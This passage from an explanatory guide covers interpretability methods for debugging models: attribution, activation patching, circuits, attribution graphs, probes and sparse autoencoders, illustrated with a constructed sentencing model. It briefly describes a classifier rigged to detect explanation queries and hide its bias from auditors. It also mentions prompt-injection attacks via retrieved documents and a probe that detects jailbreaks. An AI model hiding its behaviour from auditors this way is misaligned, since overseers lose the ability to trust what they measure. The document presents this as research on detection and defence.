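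A share of zero can be just as misleading. If the guidance recommended 40 months and the baseline was also 40, integrated gradients would assign the guidance a share of zero, even though *w* would still be 5/6 and removing the document would lower the output from 37.3 months to 24.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some definitions of absence even credit inputs that a model ignores. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of its ten inputs. The other seven still received a share when the Shapley calculation replaced absent inputs by averaging over past cases that matched the inputs still present.

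The same thing could happen in the sentencing case if there were a third input, the usual past sentence for the charge, which the model ignores but which always equals the guidance. Anyone who knows that the usual sentence is 60 also knows that the guidance is 60, so under this definition either input alone has the full effect of both. If the averages match the outputs already given, the guidance and the usual sentence get +11.7 months each and the facts get −9.3. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was using past sentences. A Shapley calculation that replaces absent inputs with fixed baseline values assigns zero to any input the model ignores.

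### Faults that attributions have exposed

Despite this ambiguity, attributions have helped researchers find real faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted a source tag in the corner of many of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

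DeGrave and colleagues (2021) examined models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the attribution maps highlighted text markers and image borders as well as lungs. The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

Sundararajan and colleagues found a bug in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical shares although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. In another of their networks, which sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

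In each of these cases the attribution only raised a suspicion, and someone then had to check it by altering an image, trying new data or reading the code. The cues were also easy to recognise as improper once the maps highlighted them, since a source tag, for example, is clearly not part of a horse. A large share for the sentencing guidance would not alert an engineer in the same way, because the model is supposed to use the guidance.

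### How far to trust the shares

If an attribution describes a model, it should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this for pixel maps in two ways. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and they separately trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had no real pattern to learn. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed, and many produced sensible-looking outlines of a handwritten zero for a network that performed no better than chance.

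*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that as the weights became random, maps of the plain gradient changed greatly, but maps of the gradient multiplied by the input still showed the outline of a bird. The outline came from multiplying by the input. In the sentencing case, gradient times input gives 50 for the guidance and 4 for the facts. If both learned weights are replaced with 1/2, the figures become 30 and 12. The guidance still gets the larger figure, but only because its input is 60 and the input for the facts is 24.

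*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the tasks in these experiments confounded the results, so the tasks may be responsible for some of the failures attributed to the methods. Judging by eye is also unreliable, since some maps that looked alike before and after randomisation differed when compared numerically. Despite both objections, a map that really does stay the same still fails. The checks are only a minimum, though, because a method can pass both and still explain a particular output poorly.

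Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfectly computed Shapley value. Suppose that the facts are the same in the baseline and the case, and that only the guidance differs, with 30 months in the baseline and 60 in the case. The constructed model's output rises from 29 to 54, so the guidance must get a share of 25. Now consider what would happen if the guidance fell from 60 to 55:

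- In the constructed model, the sentence would fall by about four months.
- In a model whose output reaches 54 when the guidance reaches 50 and then stays there, nothing would change.
- In a model whose output overshoots to 60 months when the guidance is 50 and then comes back down to 54, the sentence would get longer.

The guidance gets the same share, 25 months, in all three models. The theorem generalises this example to any method that is complete and *linear*, meaning that when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For any two ways a model might respond to an input near the case at hand, a user who sees only the shares cannot be sure of telling them apart better than by random guessing. This holds if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary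 neural networks. The plain gradient distinguishes the responses better, as long as the change in the input is small enough.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on real data, ten for each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. The second question is the one an engineer would ask about a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

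Attributions still work under stronger assumptions. Because the constructed model is linear, dividing the guidance's +16.7 months by its distance of 20 from the baseline recovers *w* exactly. But nobody can assume that a large language model is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs, as in the counterfactual test. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this method is impractical for searching a whole case file.

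Retraining can also change the shares assigned to inputs. The scorecard put a weight of 1/3 on the guidance and 1/2 on the usual past sentence, but because those two inputs nearly always agree, another training run might reverse the weights with almost no effect on accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same across retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where two inputs are interchangeable.

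This matters a great deal to a bank that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for its decision, or to an engineer comparing rankings before and after a repair. It matters less to someone debugging one fixed model, because that model's ranking can be accurate even if its successor's differs. Averaging would also be very expensive for a large language model, which few organisations can afford to train even once.

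A model's builders can also rig it to mislead these methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that both run the model on artificial inputs that look unlike real ones. Its rigged classifier detected such inputs and gave unbiased outputs for them, while still making biased decisions about real people. A sentencing model could similarly be rigged to output 54 months for the complete file and for the facts alone, and 40 for the guidance alone and for the empty file. Its Shapley shares would then be +14 for the facts and zero for the guidance, however it used the guidance in complete files. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). A simple precaution is to edit one figure in an otherwise complete file, as in the counterfactual test, because the model then has no missing document to detect. An engineer debugging her own model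 seldom has to worry about sabotage, but a defence lawyer examining a vendor's product might.

### Anchoring numbers in language models

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) compared attributions with measured behaviour on a problem close to the constructed case, namely how much an arbitrary number shifts a model's estimate. The six models, listed in the table below, were all small and, by 2026 standards, old.

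In one prompt, a spinner had stopped at 10, and the model had to judge whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than 10, then guess the percentage. A matching prompt used 65. There were five such questions, each tested with the pair 10 and 65 and with another pair 55 apart, such as 15 and 70, which made ten comparisons per model. A sixth question, from the original experiment on people, served as a control. Valencia-Clavijo left it out of the totals because it might have been in the models' training data.

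Valencia-Clavijo measured behaviour by calculating the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, and from these the expected answer. For the attribution, Valencia-Clavijo calculated Banzhaf values by running all 16 combinations of four prompt fields (the scene, the comparison, the question and the number). The final score was the number's average contribution to the log-probability of each of the 101 answers. The table is a count from the published results for each prompt.

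| Model | Change in expected answer with the higher number, in percentage points | Comparisons in which the answer rose | Comparisons in which the attribution score moved the same way as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 11.6 to 35.7 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi-2 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | −5.9 to 53.3 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-2 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
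| Falcon-RW-1B | 13.2 to 29.2 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.3 to 10.6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The higher number raised the expected answer in 58 of the 60 comparisons, but the attribution score moved in the same direction as the answer in only 40. The mismatch was clearest in GPT-Neo, whose answers rose every time while the score fell in eight of ten comparisons. An engineer who looked only at the change in attribution would have missed the anchoring in that model.

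Part of the disagreement probably arises because the score gives all 101 answers equal weight. If the spinner's number makes "60%" more likely and "10%" less likely by the same factor, the expected answer rises but the average contribution stays at zero. The score measures whether the number makes percentage answers more probable in general, not the direction in which it shifts them. Attributing the expected answer itself would have been a fairer comparison. The meaning of "absent" is also a problem, because removing the number leaves an unfinished sentence that ends "stopped at."

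Valencia-Clavijo also combined behaviour, attribution and statistical significance into one sensitivity score, but the measured shifts are more useful. Phi-2 ranked second on the score and Falcon fifth, although Falcon's smallest shift was larger than Phi-2's largest. The significance tests also treat the 101 answers to one prompt as separate observations, as Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges, so they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to other prompts.

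A word with a large share of an output is not necessarily a source of error. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) applied Shapley values to single words. One prompt asked models to estimate the number of jellybeans in a jar after a friend had guessed 750. The models tended to choose 800 from the four options, and "750" had the second-largest share, after the chosen option itself, which suggests that the friend's guess skewed the answer. Another prompt asked how many times the letter "r" occurs in "barrier". GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave the right answer, 3, only when the prompt added that a friend insisted on 4. The wrong number again had the second-largest share, but this time it favoured the correct answer, so deleting it would have made the models answer incorrectly.

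### Long inputs

Language models now often answer from many retrieved documents, and *context attribution* methods try to identify which passages affected the answer. Calculating exact Shapley values for so many passages is impractical. A faster method, *leave-one-out*, deletes each passage in turn and records how the output changes, but it fails when passages repeat one another. If a clerk attaches the sentencing guidance twice, deleting either copy leaves the output at 54 months, so both copies score zero. The Shapley value of each copy would be +11.7.

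Several methods offer a compromise. ContextCite deletes random groups of passages and fits a linear model to the results, while AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. *TracLLM* (2025) combines leave-one-out-style scores with a search that narrows down the candidates. *AttnTrace* (2025) addresses the same problem for attacks in which someone has hidden instructions or false information among the documents. Such an attack resembles the version of the sentencing fault in which someone supplies a document recommending 114 months. Attribution works well in these cases because there is a single text responsible.

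It is harder to test whether these methods work. A common test deletes the top-ranked passages and measures how much less probable the model's response becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out that this favours methods that compute their scores by deletion. The paper instead checks whether the model can still answer correctly. With the model Qwen3-32B and six passages per question, keeping only TracLLM's top three passages preserved the entire accuracy gain from the full set. Removing those three lost only 44% of that gain, which suggests that the remaining passages contained much of the same information.

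In their main experiment, Trinh and colleagues tested whether a model's existing knowledge affects how four methods rank the passages it is given. They fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked 1,987 questions, each accompanied by three passages from that collection and three from other documents. They argue that a passage that supports the answer should rank equally high whether or not the model has already learned its contents. The rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the original and fine-tuned models was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods. Some of this change may be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to guess which passages the model had already learned. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

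If the model would give the same answer without a document, a low score is correct for an engineer deciding whether to delete that document. But she should not infer that the information in it had no influence. Suppose the sentencing model had seen so many past cases that it had memorised 60 months as the recommendation for this offence. It would output 54 with or without the guidance document, so every method based on deletion would give the document a share of about zero. The recommendation, now stored in the weights, would still be adding 30 months to the sentence.

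## Testing which internal components carry the error

Counterfactual tests that change a document can't distinguish a model that overweights the guidance from one whose reading of the facts shifts towards it, and neither can attributions. To tell them apart, an engineer has to run a counterfactual test inside the network by changing one component's activation, letting the rest run as usual and recording what happens to the output.

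Most language models are *transformers*, which have two main kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text, for example from the guidance document to the place where the model writes its answer. *Feed-forward modules*, or MLPs, process the information at each position and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. These components are arranged in layers, and each component adds its result to a running total, the *residual stream*, which passes to later layers. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 144 attention heads.

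### Ablation

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero. Suppose one hidden unit in the constructed model carries the guidance figure *g*, so its activation is 60 when the guidance recommends 60 months. The model's output is *f*/6 + 5*g*/6, so when *f* is 24, zeroing the unit gives 24/6 + 0 = 4 months.

The output clearly depends on this unit. But without the guidance, the model would recommend 24 months, not 4. The rest of the network processes a zero in this unit as a recommendation of zero months. The engineer could instead substitute the unit's average value over many files, which is called *mean ablation*. If that average is 40, the output is 37.3 months. As with Shapley values, the result depends on what she chooses "absent" to mean.

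Ablation also picks out every component the output needs, including those unrelated to the error. Removing the part of the network that turns an estimate into written digits would ruin the recommendation too, but the engineer would learn nothing about the guidance.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* avoids this problem by replacing an activation with its value from a second, slightly different run. In the constructed case it takes four steps:

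1. Run the original file, with guidance of 60. The output is 54 months.
2. Run a copy in which the guidance is 30, and save the activations. The output is 29.
3. Run the original file again, but overwrite the chosen unit's 60 with the saved 30 and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new output with the first two.

Here the patched output is 29, so the unit accounts for the whole 25-month difference. If patching another unit gave 44 months, that unit would account for 10 of the 25, or 40%. A component that does the same thing in both runs, such as the one that writes digits, accounts for none of it.

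Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this *indirect effect* as

IE = *m*(*x*_clean | do(*a* = *a*_patch)) − *m*(*x*_clean),

where *a* is the activation, *m* is some number measured from the output, and "do" marks an intervention. In the example it is 29 − 54 = −25. For a language model, *m* is usually the difference between the scores of two possible next words, such as "is" and "are".

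Patching can distinguish the original model from the one whose estimate of what the facts warrant drifts with the guidance. Suppose the engineer has found the unit that holds this estimate in each model. In the original model, the unit holds 24 in both runs, so copying its value from the run with guidance of 30 into the run with guidance of 60 leaves the output at 54 months. In the drifting model, it holds 28.5 when the guidance is 30 and 51 when the guidance is 60. Copying the 28.5 into the run with guidance of 60 gives 28.5 + (60 − 28.5)/3 = 39 months. The change in the estimate therefore accounts for 15 of the 25 months' difference between the runs, and she should direct the repair to that estimate.

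### A cheaper estimate

Nobody labels the units in a real network, so the engineer has to patch many components, often at many positions in the text, and each patch needs its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient × (*a*_patch − *a*_clean).

For the guidance unit, this gives 5/6 × (30 − 60) = −25, which is exact because the constructed model is linear. The estimate can be badly wrong in other models. If the output levels off at 54 months once the guidance reaches 50, the estimate at 60 is zero, although a real patch would lower the output from 54 to 29.

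*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with real patches on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects, and it was worst on factual recall. In one GPT-2 example, a head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so an engineer who patched only the top twenty candidates would have missed it.

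Most of the error came from the way later layers responded to the change, so one could not predict it by inspecting the patched component alone. Zhang and Wang propose a warning score that compares the estimate with the curvature it ignores. In one small model, their recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those were false alarms. They also correct the estimate by adding the missing curvature back. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of this correction reduced the error from 20% to 4% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. It is sensible to use the estimates to shortlist components and then actually patch those components.

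### When another component takes over

Even an exact patch can miss a component that matters. Suppose two units each hold the guidance figure, and the later layers use the higher value. The table gives the output in months.

| Units patched | Copying 30 into the run with guidance of 60 | Copying 60 into the run with guidance of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54 | 29 |
| Either one alone | 54 | 54 |
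| Both | 29 | 54 |

In the first direction, patching either unit alone doesn't change the output, so an engineer who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither carries the guidance. Only patching both brings the output down to 29. In the other direction, each unit alone seems to carry the entire effect. If the later layers used the lower figure instead, the results for the two directions would swap.

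When a backup compensates for a disabled component, researchers call it *self-repair*. The best-known case comes from Wang and colleagues (2023), who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled those heads, other heads took over the copying, though patching heads one at a time had shown little effect from these backups.

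*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how the effects of backup heads change when the main heads are removed. It used 1,000 pairs of sentences and measured each head's effect on the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. One backup head added 0.05 to this gap in the intact model and 0.31 without the main heads. Another reduced the gap by 0.36 in the intact model but increased it by 0.24 without the main heads. However, three of the four backup heads most similar to the main heads had about the same effect either way, so "backup" is too simple a description of them.

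The direction of the patch mattered as much as it does in the table. For one of the main heads, copying its normal activation into an altered sentence raised the gap by 2.58. Copying the altered activation into the normal sentence lowered the gap by only 0.29. The head ranked first by one measure and twelfth by the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the two directions differ by an interaction term, which is

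*Y*(60) − *Y*(30, unit from 60) − *Y*(60, unit from 30) + *Y*(30)

when written for the constructed case, with *Y* as the output. With two units and the higher figure winning, that is 54 − 54 − 54 + 29 = −25. It is zero if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it simply add up. A large value warns the engineer that the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, but it doesn't identify the partner. Finding the partner means testing combinations, and 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs.

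### Circuits

A *circuit* is a group of components that together produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the names task has 26 heads. Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its *faithfulness*, which is how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything else.

The effects of a circuit's parts do not simply add up. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the circuit's 26 heads, the gap between the two names fell by about 4.8, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is working, but push the output towards the wrong name once it is gone. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore requires several kinds of evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

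A whole attention head is also an awkward unit for debugging, because it may do many unrelated jobs. Marks and colleagues built circuits from smaller units, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few patterns. They treated each feature as a node and added an *error node* for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. They estimated each node's effect with attribution patching or, in most experiments, a more accurate version based on integrated gradients. They discarded nodes whose estimated effect fell below a threshold, then did the same for the connections between nodes.

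Marks and colleagues tested the method on grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They measured faithfulness as

[*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)],

where "nothing" means that every node is mean-ablated. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 to explain half. The comparison flatters the features somewhat, since a single error node can contain a great deal of information, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early layers respond to particular words that differed between the discovery and test sentences.

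The circuits they could interpret in detail were less complete. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", they examined one circuit of 86 nodes and another of 223, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Both made sense, with some features detecting whether the main subject is plural and others detecting where the clause about the teacher ends. Together, these features favour "have" over "has". But the circuits account for only about a fifth of the behaviour, so the error an engineer is looking for could be in the rest.

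### Tracing a wrong answer

An *attribution graph* maps the steps behind a single output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, to imitate a model's feed-forward modules. They replace those modules with the transcoder, add back its errors on the prompt being studied, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effects between features are then linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions that can be drawn as arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers then change features in the original to check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

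A companion study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applied the method to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example resembles over-reliance on guidance. The user asked the model for 5 times the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided the user's 4 by 5 and reported the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new figure. On a problem the model could solve, it gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

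In another example, the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The model has features that promote an "I can't answer" response by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress them, even though the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote. When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiarity features, the model declined to answer. This implies that recognising a person can trigger an answer even when the model lacks the fact requested, which gives an engineer a specific fault to correct.

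Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, traced an arithmetic error to a single feature. They replaced the feed-forward modules of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and had the model evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7 and got 105. The computational graph for the faulty step contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

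Zhao and colleagues found the faulty step with a classifier trained on the shapes of these graphs. Given a wrong step and a correct step of synthetic arithmetic, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best rival method. On school maths problems the figure was 70%, but it fell to 57% when the classifier had been trained on synthetic arithmetic, so the signs of error seem to differ from task to task. They call the repair a proof of concept, and two corrected sums are too few to show how often it would work.

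Failures on ordinary benchmarks are harder to trace. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on instructions, agent tasks, maths and code. They asked why the model chose a wrong word over a right one. This method requires a single point where the answer went wrong and a replacement word that corrects it, and only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark met their conditions. Outside maths, scores for the input words alone explained most of these failures. In one case, the user had forbidden commas, and the smallest model gave the word "commas" too little weight, while a larger model did not. Many maths errors remained unexplained even with a graph of the model's internal activations, perhaps because the graph treated all the activations at one position and layer as a single node.

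Attribution graphs also can't fully explain why a model over-relies on a user's hint. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed, so the graph can show that information moved from the hint to the answer but not why the model attended to the hint. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread adds a method for breaking down attention. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, so an engineer looking for a safeguard that failed to switch on must already suspect which one it was.

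### Prompt text against stored knowledge

A sentencing model might take the figure of 60 months from the guidance document or from its memory of past cases. The natural components to test would be attention heads if the figure came from the document and feed-forward modules if it came from memory. Research on *knowledge conflicts*, where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, partly supports this division. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied models that take both images and text. When an image contradicted common knowledge, a small set of attention heads in the upper layers determined which of the two the model followed. Attention generally pushed the output towards the image, while the feed-forward modules pushed it towards stored knowledge.

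*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues (2025) that found two ways a language model can lose information from a document. The heads that copy from the document may fail to retain the information, or the feed-forward modules may overwrite it with what they have stored. The same paper reports that even an irrelevant passage can stop a model from giving an answer it learned in training, which happened in more than 60% of cases when Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested six models. A change in output after a document is added therefore does not show that the model used the document's contents.

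Yu and colleagues (2023) identified heads that promote either the prompt or the model's memory, which suggested that engineers could adjust how much a model relies on each by strengthening or weakening one head. But *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes later work in which such heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict between prompt and memory changed slightly. If that also happened with sentencing guidance, a head that carried the guidance in one file might carry the model's memory in the next, and suppressing it would reduce over-reliance in some cases and increase it in others.

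The source of an error may also be spread across many components. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied models that had learned contradictory facts in training. Patching a handful of the top heads didn't change which fact the model gave. Patching 30 heads from across the network worked much better than patching any one layer. Memorised guidance would be especially hard to test, because the engineer can't edit it as she would a document. She could compare the file with one for a different offence, where the memorised recommendation is 30 months, but the facts would differ too.

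### How the comparison can mislead

Patching can reveal only what differs between the two runs. Suppose the engineer changes the facts for the second run but not the guidance. The guidance unit then holds 60 in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even though it contributes 50 of the original 54 months.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a real example in the names task. Some comparison sentences swapped the two names, so that one still occurred twice, and others used three different names. With three different names, a certain head ranked second in the network. With swapped names, it fell out of the top 26 because it helps detect the repetition, which was present in both runs. Both measurements were correct, but they tested different things. The choice of metric matters too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier methodological work that a patching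 result is evidence that a component contributes under one particular setup and doesn't explain the model's whole method.

Patching part of an activation introduces another risk. Features are often spread over several units, so researchers look for a *subspace*, a combination of units that seems to carry the information, and patch only that. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose one unit holds the guidance figure, but no later layer uses that unit. A second unit always holds 0 in normal use, though changing its value by 1 would change the output by 5/3 of a month. The guidance figure reaches the output by some other route.

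The engineer patches the sum of these two units and leaves their difference unchanged. The units hold 60 and 0 in the run with guidance of 60, and their sum is 30 in the run with guidance of 30. To reduce the sum from 60 to 30 while keeping the difference at 60, the patch must set the units to 45 and −15. This lowers the second unit by 15, which reduces the output by 25 months, from 54 to 29. Neither unit carries the guidance to the output in normal use, so this seemingly perfect result is misleading. She could catch the mistake by copying the full values of both units from the run with guidance of 30. The units would then hold 30 and 0, and the output would stay at 54.

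According to *Position* (2026), activation patching assumes that no such dormant routes exist, that the chosen components cover every causal route, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. The paper argues that researchers should state these assumptions when they make causal claims.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many causal claims about features are too weak to support debugging. They say the features are often *non-specific*, because changing one affects several behaviours, and *inconsistent*, because the same change works on one input and fails on a similar one. They also call the explanations *underdetermined*, because several features can seem to control the same behaviour, with nothing to show which is the real cause. They write that "the debugging analogy collapses"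 when this happens.

Most of their evidence concerns sparse autoencoders and attempts to steer models with them. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found using chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. They do not test activation patching, but self-repair and the role-swapping heads suggest that the criticism applies to it too.

One reply is that a debugging explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts what interventions will do. A programmer can often fix a bug either in a function or in the code that calls it. If the guidance figure passes through three units in turn, patching any of them changes 54 to 29, and there is no point arguing over which is the true source. When two units back each other up, "either is sufficient" is a better explanation than naming one of them, because it predicts every entry in the table. *Certified Interventional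 Fidelity* (2026) makes this idea more exact by treating a patching claim as an average effect over a stated population of interventions. An engineer could specify the files, comparisons and components in advance, then check the prediction on files she hasn't used.

This answers the objection of underdetermination fairly well. Lee and colleagues themselves want explanations that make predictions, and would use new kinds of input to choose between rival explanations. But it does not justify an inconsistent explanation, which fails the predictive test by definition. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs do only moderately well on that test, since they predicted the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

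The reply does not address non-specific features either. If the guidance unit also represents the defendant's age, suppressing it would change how the model treats young defendants, even if its effect on over-reliance were perfectly predictable. The engineer needs to know what else the unit represents before she alters it.

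## Reading what internal features represent

Suppose patching shows that one unit in the sentencing model accounts for the whole difference between 54 months and 29. The engineer still doesn't know what the unit represents. It may hold the figure from the guidance document, or it may hold the highest number of months mentioned anywhere in the file. Both were 60 in the first run she compared and 30 in the second. If the unit holds the highest number and the next file quotes a statutory maximum of 240 months, its value will jump to 240, and a repair designed for the guidance figure will have unintended effects.

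She could distinguish these two readings by editing the file further, but only after she had thought of both. In a real network, the information is also more likely to be a pattern across thousands of activations than a single number in one unit. Researchers have several tools for turning such patterns into something a person can read.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. The engineer collects activations from many inputs for which she already knows the answer to some question, and fits the formula

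estimate = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. (These weights have nothing to do with the *w* of the constructed case.) For a yes-or-no question, a further function converts the result into a probability. To look for the guidance figure, she would run the model on a thousand files, record the activations at one layer, label each file with the number in its guidance document, fit the formula, and test it on new files.

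A probe can pass this test while reading something else. Suppose the guidance in all her files recommends 2.5 times what the facts warrant, such as 60 when the facts warrant 24. A probe that multiplied the model's estimate of what the facts warrant by 2.5 would be right every time. But in a file where the facts warrant 24 and the guidance recommends 30, it would still output 60. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the weaknesses of probes that they detect correlations rather than causal variables, and so depend on carefully chosen data. She should edit the files so that what the facts warrant and what the guidance recommends vary independently.

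Even a probe that does read the guidance shows only that the information is present. If a unit holds the guidance figure but no later layer uses it, a probe on that unit will read the figure accurately but will not help explain the sentence.

Within these limits, probes work better than many researchers expected. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a probe on the model Gemma 2 9B to recognise when users want help with something harmful. Some of the harmful requests used *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. The team tested the probe on new collections of prompts, with jailbreaks it had not seen. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt picked at random from these collections, the probe would rank the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big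 convert to probes".

But a probe detects only the property someone trained it to detect. If the engineer has never considered that the unit might hold the highest number in the file, she won't build a probe for that.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders propose candidates without any labels. An SAE has two halves. The *encoder* converts an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *s*, and the *decoder* tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

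*s* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*s* + *b*_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off for any given input. Each column of *W*_d is a *direction*, the pattern that one feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every concept across the whole list, and the list would be no easier to read than the original activation. Many versions add up the feature strengths instead of counting the active features, because a count is awkward to optimise.

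*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an SAE that rewrites the 3,584 activations at one layer of Gemma-2-9B as 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on a given input.

The features start out unlabeled. To label one, a researcher collects passages that activate it strongly and looks for what they share. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably stands for mathematics, while one that responds to "freind" and "adress" probably stands for spelling mistakes. Labeling 16,384 features by hand would take too long, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes the labels. A second model then uses each label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The better its predictions match the actual activations, the higher the label's score.

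### Ranking features by their effect

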